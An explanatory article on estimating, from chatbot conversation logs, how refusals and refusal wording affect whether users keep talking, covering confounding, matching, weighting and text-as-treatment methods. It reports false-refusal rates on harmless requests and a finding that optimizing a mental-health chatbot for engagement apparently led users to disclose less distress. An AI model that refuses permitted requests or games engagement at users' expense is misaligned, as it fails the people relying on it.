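# Estimating the Effects of Chatbot Safety Behaviors from Conversation Logs

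## What conversation logs record and why simple comparisons mislead

Developers train the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to use safety behaviors in some situations. A safety behavior is a feature of a reply meant to prevent harm, such as refusing a request, adding a warning, answering only part of a question or pointing the user to a helpline. Some refusals are one curt sentence, while others give reasons or offer an alternative. A developer might want to know whether refusing, or refusing in a certain way, changes what users do next. For example, refusals might drive people away or lead them to rephrase the request and try again, and giving a reason might make a refusal easier to accept.

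A conversation log stores real users' messages and a deployed model's replies, with whatever metadata the operator kept. Companies hold enormous logs, and researchers have published several million conversations. But a log contains only what each user did after the reply the model gave, not what the same user would have done after a different one. This is hard to estimate for refusals because models refuse some kinds of request far more often than others, and the people who send those requests tend to behave differently from other users whatever reply they get.

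### What users do after a reply

The simplest outcome is re-engagement, which means that the user sends another message in the same conversation. It can be measured in any log that keeps the text of both sides. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of refusals in public logs, measures whether the user writes again after the model's first reply. Companies often add a time limit. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the signals that Meta collects from its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These include whether the user continues within 10 minutes, emoji reactions, written feedback and requests to regenerate a reply. The team tried to predict many of these signals but used only two, continuation and the thumbs-up, to select training data, because those performed most consistently.

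Re-engagement is easy to count but hard to interpret. A user who leaves after an answer may have got what they came for, while one who keeps writing after a refusal may be trying to get around it, and a count of further messages treats only the second as engaged. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, Kireyev found that 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

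A user's next message can help show how they responded to a refusal. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to sort users' next messages in 489,283 exchanges from 2023 to 2025 by whether the user accepted the answer, checked it or challenged it. When people were seeking information, refusals were associated with challenges. One human reviewer agreed with 92% of a sample of the "challenging" labels and 89% of the "checking" ones, but nobody measured how many challenges the model missed. A bigger problem for studying refusals is that the sample includes only replies that drew a further message, so it leaves out cases where a user read the refusal and closed the window. If refusals make some people leave, those who stay are probably more stubborn, and a high rate of challenges among them may partly reflect that. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*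 (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also treats follow-up messages as implicit feedback. Training a model on the content of that feedback improved its answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

Few people give ratings, though ratings would seem more direct. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in about 2% of conversations. Because refusals are a small share of replies, a log of that size would contain very few rated refusals.

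An operator that can recognize its users can also see whether they return on a later day. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, use return visits as an outcome for Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. They would have preferred to measure whether users' depression eased, but the standard questionnaire, the PHQ-9, proved impractical at their scale because surveys burden users and the people who stop answering differ from those who continue. Return visits can be recorded without a survey. They support this choice with evidence that heavier use of Ash is associated with larger improvements on the PHQ-9.

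The same work gives reason for caution about engagement outcomes. In simulated conversations, the team selected replies to maximize how often users agreed with the chatbot. Predicted return visits rose, but users also wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress, which the team attributed to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. A change in safety behavior could raise retention in the same way.

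Conversation logs omit much of what matters. Biswas and Lin could not see whether anyone opened a cited source or looked elsewhere. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) notes that public logs lack information about users' prior knowledge, their goals outside the conversation and what they later learned. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), which examines a sample of shopping conversations, treats purchases as missing data because the absence of a purchase from a log is not evidence that the person bought nothing.

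Logs also don't show the harm that a refusal prevented. Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbor's phone, is refused and writes nothing more. They may have dropped the idea, found instructions through a search engine or asked a different chatbot. The log is the same in each case. Logs therefore capture the downsides of refusing (departures, complaints, repeated attempts) but mostly miss the benefits. An operator that tuned its refusals using only logged outcomes would tend to refuse less over time.

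### Two public logs

Outside researchers lean heavily on two collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They differ in ways that decide which analyses are possible.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, published one million conversations from a free website that they ran between April and August 2023. Without registering, visitors could talk to one model, compare two that they had picked, or compare two anonymous ones. The conversations come from about 210,000 IP addresses and are spread very unevenly across 25 models. The default was the open model Vicuna, whose 13-billion-parameter version accounts for about 490,000 conversations, compared with 7,304 for GPT-4. The website's operators describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Some clusters of near-identical prompts look as if a script submitted them. *How User-AI Mistreatment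 Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) accordingly treats the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe models and often open with adversarial or explicit prompts. The 777,453 English conversations average fewer than two exchanges each (1,498,473 in total), so a typical one offers a single chance to see how a user reacts.

WildChat is a dataset of conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's GPT models through a chatbot on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The first release held one million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and exists in two versions. The restricted version includes conversations that an automated moderation tool flagged as unsafe, which is where refusals concentrate. The openly available version leaves those conversations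 out.

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to August 2023 | March 2023 to July 2025 (larger release) |
| Models | 25, from several developers | OpenAI's GPT models |
| Record of the model | Model name | Exact version served |
| Time of each conversation | Not released | Recorded |
| Link between one user's conversations | None | Scrambled ("hashed") IP address |
| Location | Not released | Country and state |
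| Randomness settings | Not released, though users could change them | Recorded for each message |
| Moderation scores | Included | Included |

The randomness settings in the table include temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. When temperature is above zero, a model can answer a prompt one time and refuse the same prompt the next. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifier, so researchers can't use it to study return visits. It also has no ratings, because Zheng and colleagues withheld the votes that some users had cast.

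WildChat's hashed addresses are a rough substitute for user accounts, since several people can share an address and one person can use many. After dropping 3,099 addresses that together had produced 677,000 conversations, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) had about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or 1.4 per address, and it advises caution with any user-level result. It also found huge, irregular spikes in traffic late in the period and limited its analysis to conversations before September 2024. By contrast, of the risky conversations with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo that Kireyev analyzed, 92.9% came from an address with more than one conversation in that set. A modest number of persistent users can therefore account for a large share of the refusals in a log.

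*ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection, avoids the artificial setting by gathering conversations from April 2023 to October 2025 that people had posted through public links on the chatbots' own platforms. It points out that users may behave more respectably when they know researchers are recording them than they would in private. But the collection has its own selection problem, because people choose which conversations to share. They are presumably unlikely to share one that ended in a refusal unless the refusal was funny or outrageous.

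### Why operators seldom run the experiment

A randomized experiment would settle many of these questions. The operator would randomly assign users to get a refusal or an answer, so that the two groups would be alike on average in everything except the reply. Technology companies routinely run such experiments, called A/B tests, but Kireyev describes several obstacles to running them on refusals.

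In an experiment on refusals, the model has to answer some prompts it would otherwise refuse. For dangerous requests, that means deliberately providing dangerous material. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020), a review of methods for drawing causal conclusions from text data, gives the textbook parallel of smoking, where researchers cannot ethically assign people to smoke to see how long they live. The objection is much weaker for false refusals, where the model turns down a harmless request, so an operator could ethically randomize how it handles those. But the results would describe harmless requests and might not apply to risky ones.

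Many businesses that want an answer cannot run the test. Companies that run companion apps, customer-service bots and role-play sites often rent a model through a provider's fixed interface, so they cannot change when it refuses. They could send half their users to another provider's model, but that model would also differ in ability, style, speed and price, any of which might explain a difference in user behavior.

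Researchers also cannot run experiments on the past. To estimate how refusals by the March 2023 version of GPT-4 affected its users that year, they have only the logs from that time.

Even a company with full control of its model tends to test changes in refusals together with other changes. Nie and colleagues report seven-day tests in which Meta typically gave a new model version to 10% of traffic and compared it with the current version on another 10%. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight newly deployed versions raised engagement. Across all 15 versions, the false refusal rate on user traffic fell from above 20% to below 5%. But the models also became less preachy, more upbeat and better at following instructions, and they gained the ability to generate images, so the tests cannot isolate the effect of fewer refusals on engagement.

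### How the mix of requests distorts a comparison

Without an experiment, an analyst has to compare the refused and answered conversations that the log happens to contain. An invented example shows how this comparison can mislead. In a log of 1,000 conversations, 800 open with a harmless request and 200 with a risky one. The model refuses 5% of the harmless requests and 50% of the risky ones. In the harmless group, users continue after 50% of answers and 45% of refusals. In the risky group, they continue after 20% of answers and 15% of refusals.

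| Request | Reply | Conversations | User continues | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Answer | 760 | 380 | 50% |
| Harmless | Refusal | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Risky | Answer | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Risky | Refusal | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| All | Answer | 860 | 400 | 46.5% |
| All | Refusal | 140 | 33 | 23.6% |

Within each group, the continuation rate is 5 percentage points lower for refused conversations than for answered ones. The bottom two rows combine the groups and show a gap of 46.5 − 23.6 = 22.9 points, which makes a refusal appear to cut the chance of continuing roughly in half. The other 18 points come from the mix of requests. Risky requests make up 100 of the 140 refused conversations (71%) but only 100 of the 860 answered ones (12%). People with risky requests seldom continue even when they get an answer, so a set of conversations made up mostly of risky requests will have a low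 continuation rate whatever the model does.

Statisticians call the feature whose effect they want to estimate the treatment, and what they measure afterward the outcome. Here the treatment is a refusal as the first reply, and the outcome is whether the user continues. Each conversation has two potential outcomes: Y(1), what the user would do after a refusal, and Y(0), what the same user would do after an answer. The effect of a refusal on that conversation is Y(1) − Y(0). An analyst can observe only one of these outcomes, because the model gives only one first reply. At best, the analyst can estimate an average effect, using other conversations to estimate the missing outcomes.

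The stand-ins fail when some variable, called a confounder, affects both the reply and the outcome. In the example, the confounder is the type of request, because risky requests are more likely to be refused and their users are less likely to continue. The raw gap is exactly the sum of the refusals' effect and the confounding. Had the model answered the 140 refused conversations instead, users would have continued in half of the 40 harmless ones and a fifth of the 100 risky ones, for a total of 40 conversations, or 28.6%. They actually continued in 23.6%, so the refusals lowered the rate by 5 points. The remaining 17.9 points, the difference between 28.6% and the answered group's 46.5%, are confounding and would exist even if refusals had no effect.

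The same pattern appears in real logs. Kireyev reports that for Koala-13b, an open model on the LMSYS website in 2023, a raw gap of 21 points shrinks to about 3 after adjustment for the content and riskiness of the prompt.

Comparing one model with another has the same problem, because different models receive different traffic. In Zheng and colleagues' counts, the moderation tool flagged a user's message in 7,083 of 31,111 conversations with the larger version of Vicuna (23%), compared with 175 of 7,578 conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo on the same website (2%). If users of the two models reacted differently to refusals, the models' ways of refusing would be only one possible explanation.

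### Three ways to adjust

The most transparent remedy is to compare refused conversations with others of the same request type, then average the differences. The loss is 5 points within each type. Weighting the two losses by the number of refused conversations gives an average loss of (40 × 5 + 100 × 5) ÷ 140 = 5 points. This is the effect on the treated (ATT), the average effect of a refusal on the conversations that the model refused. In symbols, it is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1], where T = 1 marks a refusal and E denotes an average.

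In this example, the average loss over all 1,000 conversations is also 5 points, but only because both groups lose the same amount. Suppose instead that a refusal causes a loss of 10 points for harmless requests and 2 points for risky ones. The effect on the treated (ATT) becomes (40 × 10 + 100 × 2) ÷ 140, or 4.3 points, while the average over all conversations is (800 × 10 + 200 × 2) ÷ 1,000, or 8.4. The ATT measures the effect of the refusals that users actually received. The overall average measures the effect of refusing every request instead of answering every request, a policy that nobody proposes. Researchers who study refusals usually want the ATT for that reason.

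Matching gives the same figure by pairing each refused conversation with an answered one that opened with the same kind of request. The 40 harmless refusals are matched with 40 harmless answered conversations, of which 20 would be expected to continue. The 100 risky refusals are matched with the 100 risky answered conversations, of which 20 continue. In total, 40 of the 140 matched conversations (28.6%) are expected to continue, compared with 33 of the 140 refused ones (23.6%), a difference of 5 percentage points. Matching leaves out the other 720 harmless answered conversations, which reduces precision somewhat but introduces no bias.

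Weighting keeps every conversation and changes how much each one counts. It relies on the propensity score, the probability that a case receives the treatment given what the analyst knows about it beforehand. Here the score is 0.05 for a harmless request and 0.5 for a risky one. To make the answered group resemble the refused group, each answered conversation gets a weight equal to its propensity score divided by one minus that score:

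- A harmless answer counts 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053, so the 760 of them count as 40.
- A risky answer counts 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, so the 100 of them still count as 100.

The reweighted answers have the same mix as the refusals, 40 harmless to 100 risky. Their continuation rate is 28.6%, compared with 23.6% for the refused group, which gives the 5-point loss.

With a single two-way label, the propensity score adds nothing to what the table shows. It is useful in real logs, where hardly any two requests are the same. An analyst can turn each prompt into measurements (word counts, classifier scores, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning) and use them to estimate the probability of refusal for each conversation. Comparing conversations with similar probabilities then balances all those measurements at once, on average.

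Only information from before the reply belongs in the adjustment. A refusal can change how long the conversation lasts and how annoyed the user's next message sounds, so controlling for either removes part of the effect under study. It can also introduce new bias. Keith and colleagues note that adjusting for a common consequence of two things can create an association between them where none existed.

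### What every adjustment assumes

All of these methods rest on two assumptions, and a larger log does not make either of them true.

The first is that there is no unmeasured confounder. Among conversations with the same recorded characteristics, whether the model refused must be unrelated to how the user would have behaved after either reply. In the example, suppose that half of the 200 risky conversations open with a jailbreak template, a ready-made prompt for talking a model out of its restrictions, and that the analyst has not labeled them. The model refuses 75 of these 100 and 25 of the other 100. Suppose also that refusals don't change anyone's behavior, so 12.5% of template users and 22.5% of the others continue whatever the reply. Then the 100 refusals contain 75 × 12.5% + 25 × 22.5% = 15 users who continue, and the 100 answers contain 25 × 12.5% + 75 × 22.5% = 20. These match the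 figures in the table. The analyst would report a loss of 5 points in the risky group when the true effect there was zero, and could not detect the mistake from the recorded data.

Measuring a confounder badly causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the tool that flags risky requests misses one in five at random, so that 40 risky conversations, half of them refused, are classed as harmless. Among the conversations classed as harmless, 35% now continue after a refusal and 49% after an answer, a gap of 14 points instead of 5. The adjusted estimate for all refusals is then about 9 points, nearly twice the true effect. Misses on this scale are a realistic worry. Zheng and colleagues found many harmful conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had failed to flag, and they warn that it may miss a good deal. Much research on refusals uses scores from that tool, or a similar one, to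 measure risk.

The other assumption, overlap, is that every kind of case in the comparison had some chance of receiving either reply. For the effect on the treated, it is enough that every kind of refused request was sometimes answered. If the model in the example had refused all 200 risky requests, the log would contain no answered risky requests from which to estimate what those users would have done if they had received an answer. An analyst could still produce an estimate by assuming that the 5-point loss among harmless requests also applies to risky ones, but the estimate for risky requests would then depend entirely on that assumption.

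In practice, overlap is a matter of degree. Kireyev found that Llama-2-13b-chat, a cautious Meta model that LMSYS users talked to in 2023, refused 68% of its risky prompts, and that nearly half of those prompts had an estimated chance of refusal above 90%. The few answered prompts of that kind would have to represent many refused ones, so a handful of users can change the estimate substantially. Researchers commonly drop conversations whose propensity score is close to zero or one. This makes the estimate steadier but limits it to borderline requests that the model might have answered.

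## Theory: treating a feature of a text as a cause

So far a refusal has counted as one thing, which a conversation either gets or doesn't get. But refusals differ in wording, and an operator that has decided to refuse still has to choose how. Suppose it wants to know whether polite refusals keep more users in the conversation than curt ones. Here are two possible replies to someone who asks how to get into a neighbor's phone:

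- "I can't help with that."
- "I'm sorry, but I can't help with opening someone else's phone. If you are locked out of your own, please contact the manufacturer."

If users write again more often after replies like the longer one, the reason may be that these replies are polite, that they state what the chatbot won't do, or that they suggest where else to go. Research on text as treatment, which studies properties of a text as causes, deals with the problem of separating these explanations.

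### Politeness alone, or everything that comes with it

An invented log of 800 refusals, half of them polite, shows how much the possible answers can differ. We assume that each user received one of these refusals at random, so that differences between prompts don't bias the comparison.

| Refusal | Offers an alternative | Conversations | User continues | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | Yes | 320 | 144 | 45% |
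| Polite | No | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Curt | Yes | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Curt | No | 320 | 64 | 20% |

Users continue after 164 of the 400 polite refusals (41%) and 96 of the 400 curt ones (24%), a gap of 17 points. The gap is only 5 points among refusals that offer an alternative, and the same among those that don't. The other 12 points come from the alternatives, which raise continuation by 20 points and appear in 80% of polite refusals but only 20% of curt ones.

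Both figures are causal effects. The 17 points are the effect of sending a polite reply, including everything that usually comes with politeness, which can be called the bundled effect. The 5 points are the effect of politeness with the rest of the reply held fixed, which *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) calls the isolated effect.

Whether an operator needs the isolated or the bundled effect depends on the change it plans to make. If it plans to add an apology to a fixed refusal message, it needs the isolated effect. Training its model to refuse more politely would probably also change the length and content of refusals, so the bundled effect is a better guide in that case, though the new bundle might differ from the one in the log.

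### Treatments that come in many versions

The bundled effect is an average over many different replies. Epidemiologists met the same problem with "surgery", which covers operations by surgeons of unequal skill. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) extends the notation of potential outcomes to such compound treatments. It replaces Y(a), the outcome under treatment a, with Y(a, k), the outcome under version k of that treatment. If all versions lead to the same outcome, the analyst can ignore k. Otherwise, "the effect of surgery" has no single value until the analyst specifies which surgeons operate on which patients.

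An analyst can still estimate an average effect without knowing who got which version, but must also adjust for anything that influences both the treatment and its version, even if it affects the outcome only through them. For refusals, the model's identity is one such confounder, because a cautious model may refuse more often and also word its refusals differently. VanderWeele and Hernan show that estimating the effect on the treated (ATT) doesn't require this extra adjustment when the control condition has only one version. Refusals don't meet that condition, because the control is an answer and answers vary even more than refusals.

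VanderWeele and Hernan's analysis of surgery assumes that a patient is first assigned to treatment and then to a surgeon. With text, the order is reversed. The model writes a reply, and an analyst later labels it polite or curt. They treat this case separately, using the example of people who exercise for some number of minutes and whom a researcher then sorts into those above and below 30. If the analyst has adjusted for everything that influences both the version of the treatment and the outcome, the comparison matches a particular randomized trial. In the trial for refusals, each user in one group would get a random draw from the polite refusals that the model gave in similar cases, and each user in the other group would get one from the curt refusals.

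This gives the bundled effect a precise meaning but ties it to one log. Suppose refusals without an alternative reduce continuation by 8 points and refusals with one reduce it by 2. In a log with equal numbers of each, refusals reduce continuation by 5 points on average. If the developer then updates the model so that 90% of refusals offer an alternative, the average reduction falls to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 points, although the effect of each kind of refusal has not changed. Two studies of refusals can therefore estimate different average effects and both be correct.

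Even a small edit is a compound treatment, because changing a feature of a text also changes its words. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Compared to What?*, with a language model as the reader. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. Merely paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer in 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. People may well react less to a paraphrase than a model does. Still, a study that concludes an apology in a refusal keeps users from leaving should check whether rewording the refusal without an apology has the same effect.

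### From a text to a feature

Any analysis of refusal style needs a rule that labels each reply. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) calls this rule the codebook function, g. For politeness, g(x) = 1 if reply x is polite and 0 if it isn't. A human coder, a word list or a language model can apply the rule. Egami and colleagues stress that there is no single correct rule. A rule that counts apologies and a rule that counts offers of help define different treatments, though both could be labeled "polite."

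The rule leaves out most of the text, so the analyst has to make an assumption about the omitted part. Egami and colleagues assume what they call sufficiency, which means that two texts with the same label must produce the same average response. In their example, candidate biographies are labeled for military service. If two biographies both mention service but one adds that the candidate was dishonorably discharged, voters are unlikely to respond to them the same way. A weaker version of the assumption lets responses differ as long as whatever the label omits is unrelated to the label. The invented log violates even this version, because its polite refusals offer more alternatives.

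One might expect a randomized experiment to take care of this. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, show that it doesn't, because experimenters can randomize only whole texts. They write h(x) for all the other features that affect readers, so that a reader's response depends on the pair g(x) and h(x). The isolated effect is then

effect = Σ (E[Y(1, b)] − E[Y(0, b)]) × Pr(b),

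where b runs over the possible combinations of other features. In the invented log, b is simply whether the refusal offers an alternative, and the difference is 5 points for both values.

Besides random assignment of texts, estimating this effect requires that every combination of other features occur both with and without the feature of interest. If a model always apologizes when it offers an alternative and never otherwise, no analysis of its log can separate the effects of the two. A simple comparison of readers' responses also requires what Fong and Grimmer call no aliasing, meaning that unmeasured features that vary with the measured one have no effect on readers. When a study uses a single text for each condition, applying the result to other texts requires that there be no interaction, meaning that the feature has the same effect whatever surrounds it. For example, an apology might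 soothe someone whose harmless question the chatbot has refused but irritate someone who has already received five apologies.

Political scientists rely heavily on these assumptions. Fong and Grimmer examined 29 survey experiments that used texts as treatments and appeared in two leading journals between 2015 and 2019. In 66% of them, another feature of the text could have produced the measured effect, and 97% used one text per condition. Conversation logs have an advantage here because they contain thousands of differently worded refusals.

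Suppose an analyst notices in a set of refusals that users seem to stay after those that begin with thanks, and tests that idea on the same conversations. The pattern may be noise that the analyst picked out because it looked striking. Egami and colleagues identify a second problem. The labels now depend on which users happened to get which reply, so one conversation's treatment depends on what happened in the others. They recommend splitting the data at random, developing the codebook on one part, and using the other part only once, to estimate the effect. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) recommends the same split when a language model generates the categories, and adds that people should check those categories by hand. The paper concerns trials in which text is the outcome, but the same risk applies when text is the treatment.

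Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, approach the problem from the two ends of a message. A writer intends to be polite, and a reader perceives politeness or fails to. The intervention that makes practical sense is telling writers to be polite, but only the reader's perception can affect the outcome. To estimate the first from the second, Pryzant and colleagues need three assumptions:

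- The text contains everything that influences both the reader's perception of the feature and the outcome.
- The reader perceives what the writer intended.
- Texts with the same other features sometimes have the feature and sometimes lack it.

For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to a writer's intention is the developer's instruction to refuse politely. The second assumption is then doubtful, because a user can easily read "I understand this is frustrating" as condescending. Fong and Grimmer avoid the assumption by defining the feature from the text alone. If users don't notice the politeness, that counts as part of its effect.

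### Two comparisons with different confounders

An analyst comparing refusing with answering adjusts for the prompt, which is the confounder. The reply is the treatment, and the bundled effect includes its tone, length and content. Overlap is at least possible because replies to the same prompt vary by chance when the sampling temperature is above zero.

Even in this simpler setting, overlap can appear to fail when it holds. In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) simulated data with one hidden confounder and good overlap by design. They then replaced the confounder with many sparse features, much as an analyst replaces the riskiness of a prompt with its words. The estimated propensity scores clustered near 0 and 1, and more so as the number of features grew. An estimated propensity score of 0.99 for refusal can therefore mean either that the model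 nearly always refuses such prompts or that the analyst described the prompts in too much detail. Zhang and Cai propose keeping only a small set of words that is enough to remove the confounding. They test a candidate set by using it to predict both the treatment and the outcome, then checking whether the errors of the two predictions are related. If they are, the set has left out a confounder.

A comparison of refusal styles uses only refused conversations, but the prompt can still confound it, for instance if a model apologizes more to people who ask about their health than to people who ask about weapons. Isolating the effect of politeness also requires holding the rest of the reply fixed, including any alternative it offers. The earlier rule against adjusting for anything after the reply allows this, because these features are part of the reply itself. They may still depend on the politeness,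 since language models write replies piece by piece and an opening apology can change what follows. Holding the rest of the reply fixed removes that part of the apology's effect. An analyst who wants the bundled effect should not adjust for the rest of the reply.

### Why adjusting for the whole reply destroys overlap

The analyst rarely has a list of the features that matter. Giving a statistical model the full text of the reply, or an embedding of it, would adjust for all of them at once, but the text also determines whether the reply is labeled polite. For every reply, Pr(polite | text) is either 0 or 1. It is 1, for example, for "I'm sorry, but I can't help with opening someone else's phone." The log therefore can't contain a curt reply with the same words as a polite one.

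One way around the problem is to avoid propensity scores, as Pryzant and colleagues do in a method called TextCause. They train a small language model to predict the outcome from the text, with separate predictions for texts with and without the feature, and average the difference. But Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, found that TextCause's confidence intervals almost never contained the true effect.

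Gui and Veitch instead adjust for only part of the text. They divide a text into parts that depend only on the treatment (such as "I'm sorry"), parts that depend only on other features (such as the topic), and parts that depend on both. The first kind doesn't confound anything, so an analyst can discard it. Gui and Veitch then estimate the effect of the feature with the remaining parts held fixed, averaged over the texts that have the feature. This is an isolated version of the effect on the treated (ATT).

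Nobody can mark the boundaries between these parts in an actual reply, but the procedure doesn't need them:

1. Train a language model to make two predictions from each text x: Q₁(x), the expected outcome if the feature is present, and Q₀(x), the expected outcome if it is absent. The same model also learns to predict the treatment, which discourages it from discarding information about confounders.
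2. Set the text aside and keep only the pair of predictions, Q₀(x) and Q₁(x).
3. Estimate each text's propensity score from that pair alone.
4. For each text with the feature, subtract Q₀ from the actual outcome. Correct the average of these differences for errors in Q₀, which the texts without the feature reveal.

With g for the propensity score and n₁ for the number of texts with the feature, the last step is

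effect = (1/n₁) × [Σ over texts with the feature (Y − Q₀) − Σ over texts without it (g ÷ (1 − g)) × (Y − Q₀)].

The weight g ÷ (1 − g) is the one that made answered conversations resemble refused ones in the earlier example. Gui and Veitch make predictions only for texts the model was not trained on, so that it cannot score well by memorizing outcomes.

Two replies with the same pair of predicted outcomes are interchangeable for this purpose, however different their words. Either "sorry" or "my apologies" identifies a reply as polite, but which one it uses should barely change the predictions, so the pair omits that detail. The pair no longer determines the label, which restores overlap. This works only if the predictions are good. The hardest prediction is Q₀ for a polite refusal, because the part of the model that produces it has learned only from the outcomes of curt refusals.

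Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon music reviews with simulated outcomes, setting the true effect to either 0 or 1. Its average error ranged from 0.002 to 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for the method that only predicts outcomes. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 57% to 87% of runs, far more than the other method's 0% to 2% but still short of 95%.

A later test with text from a real experiment was less favorable. In *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025) asked participants to write political arguments and asked other participants to edit them, changing only how much humility they expressed. Readers then gave 6,994 evaluations of 1,830 texts. Comparing the arguments with their edited versions gives a trustworthy estimate of the effect of humility alone. Humble arguments seemed less aggressive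 but also less informative and less persuasive. The team then selected texts and adjusted some of the ratings so that respectfulness confounded the comparison, and checked which methods recovered the true effect.

Simple word counts did much better than language models. TextCause repeatedly found no effect where one existed. In all 100 repetitions, for each of six outcomes, Gui and Veitch's method gave at least one text a propensity score of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the estimate impossible to compute. After the team dropped or capped the extreme scores, the estimates resembled the raw, unadjusted difference. The simulated data had good overlap, so the extreme scores arose because the language models encoded the treatment.

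### How much overlap a representation allows

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, work out how severe this problem can get. Let e be the propensity score that an analyst gets from some representation of the texts, such as an embedding. Let R be the lowest possible error rate when predicting the treatment from that representation. Anyone making the best possible guess is wrong about a given text with probability e or 1 − e, whichever is smaller, and R is the average of these probabilities. For any number a between 0 and ½,

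Pr(a ≤ e ≤ 1 − a) ≤ R ÷ a.

Every text whose score lies between a and 1 − a contributes a term of at least a to the average that defines R. If s is the share of such texts, then s × a can't exceed R.

Suppose a classifier uses embeddings to tell polite refusals from curt ones and misclassifies 1% of new cases. R, the lowest possible error rate, is then at most 1%. With a = 0.1, at most 0.01 ÷ 0.1 = 10% of refusals can have a score between 0.1 and 0.9, so at least 90% have almost no counterpart in the other group. An analyst can run this check in a few minutes before estimating anything. The check can show that counterparts are scarce but not that they are common, since an error rate of 10% gives an uninformative bound of 100%.

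A low R is a bad sign, but a high R can be one too, and nobody knows the right value for a real log. In the invented log, someone who knew only whether a refusal offered an alternative could guess its politeness with an error rate of 20%, so a representation with an R of about 20% carries as much information about politeness as the confounder does. An R near 0 means the representation contains the politeness label itself, and an R near 50% means it has lost the confounder.

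### Masking a refusal

Neubrander and colleagues propose removing the words that define the treatment before building the representation. Suppose the analyst defines a polite refusal as one that contains "I'm sorry, but" or "please." The longer reply from the start of this section then has these forms:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | I'm sorry, but I can't help with opening someone else's phone. If you are locked out of your own, please contact the manufacturer. |
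| Words deleted | I can't help with opening someone else's phone. If you are locked out of your own, contact the manufacturer. |
| Words replaced | [blank] I can't help with opening someone else's phone. If you are locked out of your own, [blank] contact the manufacturer. |

The second form could just as well have come from a curt refusal with the same content. It no longer contains the label, but it keeps the topic and the alternative, so the analyst can still adjust for them.

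Deletion keeps the propensity score within the range that the confounders produce, provided the remaining words give no information about the treatment beyond what the confounders give. The score for a masked text is an average of the true scores for the cases that could have produced it, so it can't fall outside the range of those scores. In the invented log, 80% of refusals with an alternative and 20% of those without one are polite, so every score would lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

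Deleting the marker words suits methods that count words, but it damages the grammar and context that language models use. For language models, Neubrander and colleagues replace the words with blanks. The blanks can also reveal the label, since the polite reply here has two and a curt version would have none. They therefore train the language model on the text with blanks and then apply it to the original text. The training text doesn't contain the marker words, so the model can't learn to predict the label from them. The guarantee no longer holds strictly in this version, so an analyst has to check the scores.

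In 1,000 simulations with word counts and a true effect of 0.5, the raw comparison was off by 0.110 on average. Adjusting for the full text reduced the error to between 0.019 and 0.090, depending on the estimator, and masking reduced it to about 0.009. With the full text, 99.98% of documents had propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 1.7% after masking.

The team also ran 100 simulations using language models on about 13,500 Amazon product reviews, with positive or negative words as the treatment. The next table gives the typical error (root mean squared) for a yes-or-no outcome. Some methods include an overlap penalty, which discourages propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 during training.

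| Method | Error in points, weak confounding | Error in points, strong confounding | Scores between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 15.2 | 23.5 | – |
| TextCause | 15.4 | 23.8 | – |
| Gui and Veitch, extreme scores dropped | 15.5 | 16.7 | 2% |
| Gui and Veitch, extreme scores capped | 19.1 | 20.9 | 2% |
| Overlap penalty, no masking | 10.5 | 14.9 | 76–79% |
| Masking, no penalty | 6.1 | 7.1 | 26% |
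| Masking and penalty | 6.2 | 10.7 | 96–98% |

Masking clearly helps, but the comparison somewhat favors it because Neubrander and colleagues derived the simulated confounders from the masked reviews. Masking therefore removed no information about those confounders. With a numerical outcome and strong confounding, Gui and Veitch's method with capped scores did slightly better than masking with the penalty. Better overlap also did not always mean smaller errors in the table. Masking without the penalty had the smallest errors, but only 26% of its scores were in the desired range.

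### Why not erase everything that predicts the treatment?

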